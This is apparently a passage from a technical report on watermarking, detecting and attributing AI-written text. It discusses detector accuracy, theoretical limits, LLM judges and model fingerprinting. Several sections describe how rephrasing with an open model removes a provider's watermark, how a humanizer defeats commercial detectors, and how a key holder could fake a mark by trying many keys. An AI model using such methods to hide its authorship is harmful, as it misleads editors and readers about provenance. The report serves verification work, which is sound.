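To test a text, the detector computes the text's embedding, derives the word list from it again and counts how many of the words, or close synonyms, are present. A paraphrase changes the wording but not much of the meaning, so the detector derives nearly the same list.

At a false positive rate of 1%, PostMark's detection rate was 96% or higher on text from all five models tested, and 46% to 73% after paraphrasing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list fell to between 16% and 24% after the same paraphrasing on two chat-tuned models. The number of inserted words sets the balance between strength and quality. GPT-4 Turbo judged the marked text at least as good as the original in these shares of comparisons:

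| Words inserted, as a share of the text | Marked text at least as good | Detected after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 84% | 21% |
| 12% | 64% | 59% |
| 30% | 55% | 98% |

Two human readers also judged the marked text at least as good as the unmarked text most of the time. They found only about 3% of the inserted words when they looked for them. For a newspaper, the bigger problem is that the rewriting model invents details to fit the words in. In a passage about an air force commander, it added "His attention to detail was evident in every aspect of the unit's operations," which nothing in the original sentence supported. In biographies written by Llama-3-8B, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 40.2% to 37.3%. The green list caused a similar drop.

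PostMark cost about $1.20 per 100 tokens at 2024 prices, or $12 for a 1,000-token article. A version with open models detected 52% of texts after paraphrasing, compared with 59% for the original.

### Rewriting with a watermarked model

A customer who runs an open model controls its sampling, so they can use it to rewrite text from the API and add any of the watermarks that providers use. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, December 2025) tested this with models from four families. The software splits the text into chunks and has the model rephrase each one while a watermark guides its choice of tokens. The detector then scores the whole text.

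Most of the prose tests used passages of about 200 tokens from Charles Dickens. With ordinary sampling, the Gumbel-max watermark gave the best balance of strength and quality. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each possible next token a random number between 0 and 1. It then raises each number to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest result. The same prompt therefore always produces the same text, which would annoy chatbot users but matters little when a customer needs only one rewrite.

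Fernandez and colleagues give an example from *A Christmas Carol* in which the rewritten passage has a p-value of 0.000017. They write that it keeps the original's tone, structure and facts. It follows the dialogue closely, but Scrooge's "more of gravy than of grave about you" has become "more of gristle than of flesh about you", which loses the pun, and the crumb of cheese is missing from his list of possible causes for the ghost. An agency could accept such changes in a product description, but in a news report it would have to recheck every name, number and quotation.

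The second model's temperature strongly affects the strength of the watermark. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote English Wikipedia passages of 400 to 600 tokens at a temperature of 0.8, the median p-value was 0.015, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would miss more than half of the passages. At a temperature of 1.0, the median was about 0.00015. French, Spanish and Russian text lost more meaning than English text at a similar watermark strength. Larger models preserved meaning better but left weaker watermarks, because their output had less entropy. Rewriting 4,000-token documents all at once cut them to 70% of their original length. Rewriting them in 500-token chunks kept 86% of the length and left a much stronger watermark.

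Code was much harder to watermark. The researchers rewrote 1,138 short Python programs that came with tests, and measured detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Model and temperature | Programs that still passed their tests | Passing programs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0 | 92% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1.2 | 89% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1.4 | 71% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 1.4 | 90% | 0% |

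The programs averaged 80 tokens in one test set and 180 in the other, so longer ones might do better. But the model can change little in a program besides variable names and comments. With the 8B model, at the setting that watermarked the most programs, nearly three in ten programs stopped working.

Fernandez and colleagues also tried choosing among unmarked paraphrases instead of watermarking the second model. Detection was weak at every setting, perhaps because paraphrases of one passage are too similar. Some keys happen to favor common phrases, which raises the scores of unmarked text, so they tried 50 keys and kept the one that behaved most like chance. They then checked the false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia articles. An agency using any keyed watermark could take the same precaution with its own old articles.

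### Asking for the mark in the prompt

A customer can also tell the model to watermark its text, for example by favoring words from a secret list. In *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried four kinds of instruction, each with its own detector, and found the approach feasible. They expect it to work better as models become more capable. Their main example is a conference whose reviewers may secretly use a chatbot. The organisers don't control the chatbot, but they can hide an instruction in the manuscript so that a reviewer who uploads it gets a watermarked review.

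*Watermarking Language Models through Language Models* (2024) uses three models. One writes marking instructions to suit the user's prompt, the second follows them, and the third is trained to recognise the marked text. These schemes cost little more than a longer prompt, but the mark depends on how reliably the model follows the instructions, and a provider's update could weaken it without warning. A trained detector also lacks the known chance distribution of a keyed hash, so the customer has to measure its false positive rate on unmarked text, and do so again when the subject matter changes.

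### Costs and limits compared

The table leaves out marks requested in the prompt, because their strength and their effect on the text depend on the instruction.

| Method | Cost | Effect on the text | Length | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing 50-token chunks from 4 candidates | 4 times the output; 20 rounds of requests per 1,000 tokens | None, averaged over keys | About 400 tokens for 80% detection in the ideal case | Weaker after 10% of tokens change; lost after a paraphrase |
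| SAEMark, 50 candidates | 50 times the output, plus a model to score sentences | Quality close to unmarked text | Several sentences | Withstands scattered word changes |
| Synonym substitution | Small models on the customer's own computer | Some clumsy or wrong words | About 200 words in the main tests | Withstands light edits; lost after a paraphrase |
| PostMark, 12% inserted | About $1.20 per 100 tokens in 2024 | Extra words and some invented claims | 100 words leave 12 to count | 46–73% detected after a paraphrase |
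| Rewriting with a marked model | One pass through a small open model | Rewords most of the text | About 200 tokens of prose; unreliable for code | As for the watermark used |

The agency's feature articles are long enough for chunk selection, which is the safest choice for journalism because it adds nothing to what the original model wrote. Ten-token chunks would make the mark stronger if the agency can tolerate the extra requests. PostMark makes more sense where paraphrasing is the main threat and a few invented details are harmless, as in fiction. For short texts and code, none of these methods can reliably determine whether a single item is watermarked.

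### What the customer's mark proves

If the agency's detector flags an article, somebody with access to the agency's key probably handled the text. The mark doesn't show whether a model wrote it, or which one. Yang and colleagues marked human-written news about as strongly as ChatGPT's answers, and Fernandez and colleagues marked text by Dickens. Even chunk selection would work if a person wrote several versions of each sentence, because detection depends only on the words and the key.

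The newspaper also needs to know that the agency chose its key before the dispute began. About one random key in 500,000 gives an unmarked article a z-score of 4.6 or higher. An agency that wanted to claim someone else's article could try keys until one produced such a score, then say it had always used that key. To rule this out, the agency could publish a hash of its key before delivering any articles, which would commit it to the key without revealing it.

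If the agency gives the newspaper the key to check the claim, the newspaper can mark texts too, and either of them could have marked a text that later tests positive. Yu and colleagues do not claim that SAEMark prevents forgery by someone who knows the key. Instead of sharing the key, the agency could run the test in front of an expert whom both sides trust, or use a public-key watermark, which anyone can check but only the agency can add.

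### What happens to the provider's mark

Choosing among candidates should leave Claude's watermark in place. Every candidate comes from Claude already watermarked, and the agency's key is independent of Anthropic's, so the choice doesn't depend on how strongly a candidate is marked. Only the first four tokens of each chunk have seeds that depend on words from an earlier request. Even if all four lost their mark, the other 46 tokens in each 50-token chunk would keep theirs.

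But the provider's mark can weaken the agency's by making the candidates more alike. In the earlier sentence about cold weather, two unmarked replies would choose the same word about 37% of the time. With the provider's watermark, that rises to 69%. The effect fades once the candidates' preceding tokens differ. If a provider used Gumbel-max with a fixed key, every candidate would be the same and the agency couldn't add a mark.

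Bahri and Wieting show that several parties can mark the same text in this way, each with its own key. A relay and the agency, for instance, could each run their own test without knowing about the other's mark. They could also combine their p-values without revealing their keys. If the relay's p-value is 0.02 and the agency's is 0.03, Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent tests, gives a combined p-value of about 0.005.

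Dividing the same number of samples among several keys weakens overall detection, though. With 50-token chunks and 32 samples, one key gave an AUC of 0.942, and five nested keys gave 0.833. The nested keys all used the same scheme, so these results don't show how well the agency's watermark would combine with Claude's or OpenAI's.

Editing does more damage to the provider's watermark. SynthID-Text scores each token together with the four before it. If an editor replaced words at the rate in the flocking passage, all five tokens would be unchanged about 53% of the time. PostMark's insertions would leave about 60% of the original tokens with the same four tokens before them, assuming that GPT-4o copied everything else exactly, which it often wouldn't.

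A full rewrite by an open model mostly replaces the provider's watermark with the customer's. If the agency drafts an article with Claude and has its own watermarked Llama rephrase it, Anthropic's detector will probably find nothing, while the agency's detector will flag the text. The newspaper could then confirm that the article passed through the agency, but it would lose its best evidence that Claude wrote the draft. An agency that wants both watermarks to stay readable should choose among Claude's candidates without rewording them.

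## Deciding whether a text was written by AI when no watermark can be read

If the agency rewrote its article with an open model, or used a provider that adds no watermark, there may be no watermark for a key holder to find. The newspaper can still run the article through a detector that analyzes the wording itself. Some detectors use an open model to measure how predictable the text is. Others are classifiers, programs trained on many examples of AI and human writing to tell the two apart.

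### Scores from a substitute model

A model usually gives higher probabilities to its own text than to a person's. In the earlier sentence about cold weather, it gave "gray" 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%. The surprisal of a word with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, so "gray" scores 1 bit and "cloudy" 4.3. The average is 1.65 bits when the model picks the word, and would be 2.45 if a person were equally likely to write any of the four. A detector can flag a text whose average surprisal is unusually low. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025) also describes versions that use each token's rank among the model's predictions, alone or together with its probability.

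The exact score requires the suspected model's probability for every token in the article, which few outsiders can get. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an older OpenAI model whose API returned only the five most likely tokens at each step, which leaves out the unlikely words that affect the score most. If an API returns only text, the verifier would have to estimate each probability by sampling. At 400 replies per token, a 1,000-token article would take 400,000 replies, and rare words would need many more.

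Verifiers therefore compute the score with an open model as a substitute. The survey reports conflicting results on how much this reduces accuracy. DetectGPT, which compares a text's probability with those of slightly altered versions, did poorly with a substitute. Another study found that OPT-125M, a very small model, worked about as well as the model that wrote the text, and sometimes better.

The user's prompt is also missing. "Gray" is much less surprising if the user asked for a description of a winter sky. Bahri and Wieting point out that a correct score would average over all the prompts a user might have typed, but detectors usually score the text as if there had been no prompt. Binoculars, a popular open detector, partly corrects for this by using two related models. It divides the text's surprisal under the first model by the average surprisal of the first model's predictions under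 the second. An unusual subject tends to raise both figures, so it affects the ratio less.

Predictable human writing can look AI-generated on all these scores. Passages from Shakespeare or the Bible often do, because they appear so many times in models' training data.

### Classifiers

A classifier doesn't need token probabilities. Its developer collects human texts, has various models write counterparts, and trains a network to tell the two apart. The developer needs an API only to generate examples, and the newspaper doesn't need access to the suspected model. Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial detectors, work mainly this way. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram trains on human texts paired with closely matched AI versions and concentrates on examples that are hard to classify.

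Withholding token probabilities hurts the scoring methods but not classifiers, which are also more accurate in most recent tests. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested four free detectors, including Binoculars, on scientific abstracts that AI had rewritten. At a false positive rate of 1%, each detector missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model. Two of the four were classifiers, so training a detector on examples does not guarantee accuracy.

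### A limit on every detector

Any detector without a key relies on differences between AI and human text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on the best possible detector in terms of the total variation distance (TV) between the two. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if AI and human text have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

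The texts that a detector flags form one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. If the detection rate can never be more than the false positive rate plus TV, or more than 100%, then

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text is 0.1, a detector's AUC is at most 0.595, not much better than guessing. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector could catch at most 11% of AI texts.

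The formula holds for any two kinds of text. Sadasivan and colleagues are pessimistic about the future because they also assume that TV, the distance between human and AI text, shrinks as models improve. They supported this assumption with tests on small networks trained on an artificial language and on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, whose larger versions were closer to human web text. To make the distance computable, they merged the vocabulary into five groups, which discards most of the differences a detector would use. GPT-2 was also trained only to continue web text. Later chat models have further training that gives them a distinctive style, so a more capable model need not write more like a typical person.

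Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a verifier often has more than one sample. Suppose that 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human sentences contain some feature, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.1 for a single sentence, and checking for the feature gives an AUC of 0.55. Counting the feature across 100 independent sentences raises the AUC to about 0.92, and across 400 to above 0.99. In the paper's analysis, detection is impossible only if TV is exactly zero, but the number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number.

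The main result of Chakraborty and colleagues assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. Sentences in one article share a subject and a style, so each adds less information than an independent one would. The paper extends the result to dependent sentences, but detection then requires more of them. The same-source assumption fails if, for example, an agency uses AI for every third article. The best possible detector would also need to know the exact distributions of human and AI text, which nobody does.

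The two results are compatible, because a small total variation distance (TV) between human and AI sentences can become a large one between long articles or collections of posts. A platform investigating a suspected bot can collect hundreds of posts, but a newspaper that receives one 60-word letter cannot get more evidence of this kind.

### Tests on unedited text

Recent tests show that AI text written from an ordinary prompt is still easy to recognise. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages, including news, novels, résumés and reviews, and matching passages from four models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) describes a smaller check with GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The research group Epoch AI used 500-word passages by 99 established writers and text from Claude Opus 4.8,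 GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also showed each model five passages by a writer and asked for a new piece in the same style.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, covering 24 public datasets. One co-author works at Pangram Labs, so the paper is not an independent test of Pangram.

| Test | Human texts | Pangram: false positives | Pangram: AI texts caught | GPTZero: false positives | GPTZero: AI texts caught |
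|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, by genre and model | 1,992 | 0–0.8% | 98–100% | 0–2.4% | 93–100% |
| *Synthetic Sources* | 200 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Epoch AI, ordinary prompts | 495 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Epoch AI, style imitations | 495 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 89% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | At most 0.01% | 97% | – | – |

A detection rate of 97% with almost no false positives means that the total variation distance between the human and AI texts was at least 0.97, well above the 0.1 in the theoretical example. The difference can shrink when someone asks the model to imitate another style. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 25% of the imitations of scientific writing, including 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote, but only 1% of the imitations of fiction.

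A detector with a zero in the table may still flag some human writing. If a detector makes no errors on *n* texts, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 1.5% for the 200 in *Synthetic Sources*. Jabarian and Imas also picked the threshold for each genre after seeing the correct answers, to show each detector at its best. For Pangram, the thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, and an ordinary user would not know to make such changes. Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram's results on medium and long passages also held up at fixed thresholds.

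Other detectors did worse on human writing. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, flagged 16 of Epoch AI's 165 pre-ChatGPT fiction passages as AI-written. An open classifier trained to recognise GPT-2 flagged between 31% and 78% of the human texts in Jabarian and Imas's test, depending on the genre. A newspaper that picks a free detector from a web search could easily end up with a similar one.

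### Short, edited and second-language writing

Very short texts may contain no evidence either way. The 2023 survey gives the example "EMNLP started in 1996" (EMNLP is an academic conference), which a person and a model would write identically. But Pangram wrongly flagged only 0.5% of human-written Amazon reviews averaging about 80 words and missed at most 0.5% of the AI versions, and it largely kept its accuracy below 50 words. Jabarian and Imas considered GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for texts that short.

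Editing causes more trouble. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took published abstracts and had Gemini 3 Flash either improve the prose or write a new abstract from the article. They then put all the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. These are the shares flagged for 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015:

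| Version | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Improved by Gemini | 64% | 38% |
| Newly written by Gemini from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer | 2% | 4% |

A researcher who wrote every sentence and had Gemini polish them is therefore much more likely to be flagged than someone who had Gemini write the abstract and then used the humanizer. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas found Pangram resistant to a different humanizer, StealthGPT, so a detector's resistance to one humanizer is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

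Whether the flags on polished abstracts are errors depends on what the user wants to know. Gemini chose many of the words, but the researchers supplied the findings and the argument. A newspaper that allows AI editing but forbids AI drafting can't use this score to distinguish them. Desai and colleagues' benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing.

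Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 15% of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Undisclosed AI use probably explains most of this difference, since neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from before ChatGPT. Karr and colleagues instead interpret it as uneven detector behavior across fields.

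The evidence on people who write English as a second language is thinner. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research that found higher false positive rates for these writers. A scoring detector could make this error because a writer with a smaller vocabulary tends to choose common, predictable words. Current classifiers may do better, but the recent tests don't show whether they do. Karr and colleagues did not test multilingual writers, and Epoch AI's human passages came from well-known authors. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 older abstracts from a leading American journal. Some of those abstracts were probably by people writing in a second language, but the journal's editors had also reviewed the text. An editor can't assume a near-zero error rate for an unedited draft by a freelancer who learned English as an adult.

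### What happens when a new model comes out

A classifier learns patterns in text from the models in its training data, and a new model's text may have different patterns. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models reduce abstracts to their key points and then write new abstracts from those points. They trained classifiers and set each to a false positive rate of 1%. A classifier typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites from the version it was trained on.

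Classifiers trained only on a company's earlier versions also usually worked on its later ones, catching more than 85% of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 later versions. But they caught only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Muse-Glimmer, the newest of Meta's models in the study. These two versions also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary, so a detector's users could compare word frequencies to see when a new model needs testing.

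Running many detectors at once doesn't solve the problem. A set of 23 classifiers, one for each version, caught nearly every rewrite, but 12% of the human abstracts were flagged by at least one of them. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions kept false positives below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram made a similar tradeoff between false positives and misses. It flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts (0.02%), while its miss rate on the rewrites ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 80% for Muse-Glimmer. Rewrites by newer models were not consistently harder for it to detect. Since the models were rewriting human work, these miss rates don't contradict the near-perfect results on text written from scratch. But they do show why the newspaper can't use a vendor's headline accuracy to judge how reliable a negative result is.

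### Asking a language model to judge

In May 2026, after readers accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story. Many people mocked the magazine for this, and the author was later cleared. The method used to deserve the mockery. In the September 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues, the judges' error rates depended heavily on when the judging model came out:

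| Judging models | AI texts missed | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 (two models) | 82–84% | 13% |
| 2024–25 (five models) | 40–48% | 36.5% |
| 2026 (eight models) | 6–13% | 3.6% |

The oldest judges labelled almost every text human, and the middle group often made both errors. The miss rates vary within each row because texts written by the 2026 models were harder for all but the oldest judges to recognise.

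Models had no consistent advantage in judging their own texts. Four did significantly better on their own texts than on those by other models of the same generation, by one to six percentage points. Three did significantly worse, by five to eight points, and the other eight showed no significant difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge overall, with an average accuracy of 99.2%, but its lowest score, 94.2%, was on its own text. If the newspaper suspects Gemini, it has no reason to prefer Gemini as the judge. An earlier study of six models found that models were generally better at detecting their own text, but the larger experiment doesn't support that finding.

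The newest models do better. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one human text in 9,687, about the same as Pangram. Their texts were longer on average than Yuan and colleagues', and they prompted the model to give quotations and reasons before its verdict, which may have helped. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. A verifier with an ordinary API account can now get a verdict about as accurate as the best commercial detector's. Human text that had been lightly or heavily edited was harder to detect, and the leading models identified about 80% of it as AI prose.

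### Why nobody can check a flag

A second expert who has a watermark's key can repeat the test and get the same p-value. That p-value is valid for the particular article because the key is random and unrelated to the writer's style. A classifier's score of 0.97 is not a p-value, and the classifier's published false positive rate is an average over other people's texts. If the writer's style resembles a model's, the risk of a false flag could be far higher than that average.

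A second expert can only run the same detector again, which would repeat any mistake it made, or try another one. Two detectors may react to the same features of a text, so multiplying their error rates would make an accusation look much more reliable than it is. Rerunning the original detector may also become impossible. On September 30, 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested, soon after they finished.

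The reasons language models give for their verdicts are weak evidence. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-V3 cited a text's detail and coherence as signs of a human author, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited the same qualities as signs of AI. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before language models existed as proof that a text was human. When they changed every year in 190 texts to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they repeated the question, so the dates had apparently not decided the verdicts.

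### How to use a flag

Institutions already act on these scores. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one of its 2026 tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 papers, more than 18% of that track's submissions, without review. Karr and colleagues recommend treating a flag as weak evidence and considering it alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. That seems right for unedited text too. Pangram's very low false positive rates justify questioning a freelancer about flagged work, but not ignoring the freelancer's explanation.

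A newspaper can also measure the detector's error rates on the kind of writing it publishes. It could run 300 articles from before 2022 through the detector, including pieces by writers who learned English later in life. If none is flagged, the false positive rate for such articles is probably below 1%. It should then have current models write articles on the same subjects, edit some of them as its staff would, and count how many the detector misses. It should repeat both checks when the detector or the leading models change. As with watermarks, the share of flagged submissions that AI actually wrote also depends on how common AI text is among all submissions.

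Jabarian and Imas suggest choosing the highest acceptable false positive rate first, then setting the detector's threshold to match. When they capped that rate at 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector they tested that still caught AI text reliably. Labels such as "mixed" need particular caution. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted both mixed and low-confidence results as AI.

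Testing several articles by the same person helps less with a classifier than with a watermark. A keyed watermark detector's errors on different articles are mostly independent, but a classifier may flag ten human-written articles because of the writer's style. Comparing the articles with the writer's older work is more useful. If the classifier flags a freelancer's articles from 2026 but not those from 2019, style alone is a less likely explanation, although the freelancer may have used AI only for editing.

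When a watermark detector is available, it helps to combine its result with a classifier's. Bahri and Wieting combined the two on text from open models. Watermarks are weakest when the prompt leaves the model little choice, and on the fifth of prompts that left the least, adding a classifier raised accuracy from 75% to over 95%. They had trained the classifier on text from the same model, so the newspaper would probably gain less from a general-purpose detector.

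## Telling which model wrote a text

Suppose a classifier flags the agency's article as AI-written, nobody can read a watermark in it, and the agency says it used Claude. A tester can identify the model behind an API by sending it chosen prompts, but the newspaper can't prompt a finished article. It can still compare the article's style with samples from the models that might have written it.

### Building a classifier

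The usual procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate models. For the agency's article, these would be Claude and the other models the relay offers, especially the cheaper ones.
2. Send every candidate the same prompts through its API, on subjects like the article's, and save the replies.
3. Train a classifier on most of the replies to predict which model wrote each one. Replies to the same prompt should all go into either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier can't score well by recognizing topics.
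4. Run the classifier on the remaining replies and record how often it mistakes each model for each of the others.
5. Score the article and interpret the answer in light of those mistakes.

For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 replies each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stopped improving at about 10,000 training replies per model, or 50,000 API calls for five models.

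To find out where the signal was, they altered the replies in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full replies | 97% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95% |
| The same words in random order | 89% |
| Letters in random order | 39% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73% |
| Replies paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91% |
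| Replies translated into Chinese | 92% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58% |

Most of the signal came from word choice. Claude used "the", "and" and "of" less often than the other models, and often referred back to the prompt with phrases such as "according to the text". ChatGPT favored "certainly" and "overall". The first token of a reply was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy. An agency would delete an opening like "Certainly!" before filing an article, and the newspaper's own software would replace the formatting, so the verifier would not see some of these cues.

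The results for paraphrasing and translation are also less reassuring than they look, because each classifier had trained on thousands of replies that the same model had rewritten with the same instruction. The newspaper can't prepare matching samples because it doesn't know whether or how the agency rewrote the article.

### Families, versions and close relatives

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how attribution changes as the candidate models become more alike. They gave 799 prompts to 19 models in eight families and trained a simple classifier on the layout, grammar, wording and meaning of the replies. With one model from each family, it was right 81.4% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. Using wording alone gave 80.1%, and layout alone 52.4%. Accuracy was lower than in Sun and colleagues' test, probably because there were more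 candidates, the classifier was simpler and the training set was smaller, at about 640 replies per model.

The researchers then had the classifier choose between two related models, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some pairs consisted of a large model and a smaller one that had learned partly by imitating it, a process called distillation.

| Pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama models of different sizes or versions (six pairs) | 61–72% |
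| Qwen3 models of different sizes (three pairs) | 62–75% |
| Two releases of DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Two versions of Mistral Small | 94% |
| A distilled model and its teacher (three pairs) | 75%, 78% and 99.6% |

The finest comparison used versions of two open models, Llama and Qwen, that had been trained further on mathematics problems, with changes of varying strength. From wording alone, the classifier distinguished the altered versions from the original 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, but it distinguished neighboring strengths only 52% and 57% of the time. A third party is therefore very unlikely to detect a slight adjustment to a provider's model from one article.

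Identifying the model family behind a text is much easier than identifying the individual model. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports 80.4% accuracy for families and 49.6% for individual models.

### Editing, length and the kind of task

Modarres and colleagues also measured accuracy across the eight families after progressively heavier editing.

| Version of the text | Accuracy |
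|---|---|
| Original | 81% |
| Up to 15 words cut from each end | 76% |
| Formatting removed as well | 72% |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols removed as well | 67% |
| A third of the sentences paraphrased | 78% |
| Everything paraphrased | 72% |
| Everything paraphrased, then all the cuts above | 56% |

Accuracy fell most for short extracts. After the heaviest editing, it was about 22% for 50 words from the beginning or middle of a reply and 27% for 50 words from the end. For complete replies of at least 400 words, it was about 50%.

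Accuracy depended even more on the task than on the editing. On prompts outside the classifier's training set, it was 95% for arguments and advice, 88% for creative writing and 85% for explanations. It was only 39% when the model combined supplied notes and 36% when it rewrote a supplied passage, because the source material determines more of the text. An article that the agency generated from a reporter's notes is closer to these last two tasks than to an essay on an open question. Similarly, *Beyond Via* (2026) reports about 60% accuracy in telling which of four model families had polished an academic abstract.

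The newspaper can identify the model more accurately if the agency discloses the prompt. It can then send the prompt to every candidate model and subtract what all the replies have in common, which leaves the differences between models. Modarres and colleagues found that this raised accuracy to 53% for combining notes and 49% for rewriting.

The samples also need to be in the same language as the article. Classifiers trained and tested on Persian were right 86% of the time, but one trained on English was right only 35% of the time on Persian.

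### Newer versions of a known model

Providers release new model versions faster than most verifiers can retrain a classifier. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, and tested them on three later versions of each. They compared earlier methods with their own, ATLAS.

ATLAS adapts a small open model to text from each model family, which requires samples but not the candidates' weights. It then compares how well the adapted models predict the article. To score a family on a token, ATLAS divides the probability from that family's adapted model by the probability from each rival's, caps each ratio at 1, and multiplies the ratios together. If three families' models give a token probabilities of 40%, 20% and 10%, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.125. ATLAS averages these scores, along with softened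 versions of them, over the whole article. Because no token can score more than 1, a few unusual tokens can't decide the result.

| Test texts | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions, subjects and style of prompt | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New subjects and a prompt that sets a persona | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Newer versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| All of these changes | 65.3% | 74.3% |

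ATLAS's errors were lopsided. With all the changes combined, it labeled 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's as Claude's. Each model family supplied the same number of texts, so at most 57% of the "Claude" labels were correct. The newspaper would see only the label and might take it as confirmation of the agency's account.

### How the customer used the model

The agency's instructions to the model can change the model's style. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* that the system prompt, the standing instructions a customer gives a model, explained 24.4% of the variation in replies from four model families. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that a persona prompt lowered the identification rate by 9 to 16 percentage points, even when the tester chose the questions.

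Sampling settings can also affect how accurately a classifier identifies the model, although the settings themselves are hard to infer from the text. Sun and colleagues could identify which of five temperatures had produced a Llama reply only 38% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But when Ko and colleagues applied the same classification method to seven small open models, raising the temperature cut its accuracy from 90% to 70%. A verifier should therefore collect samples at several temperatures and with several system prompts.

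Text with more than one author is even harder to attribute. When models revised or continued human writing, ATLAS identified the right one of the seven only 42% of the time. Models also imitate each other within a conversation. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, had cheaper models take over conversations that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had begun. When DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, a classifier recognized 97% of its replies as not Sonnet's, but only 72% when DeepSeek had taken over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. If the agency asked Claude for an opening and had a cheaper model continue it, the classifier might attribute the whole text to Claude.

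### When the true author is not on the list

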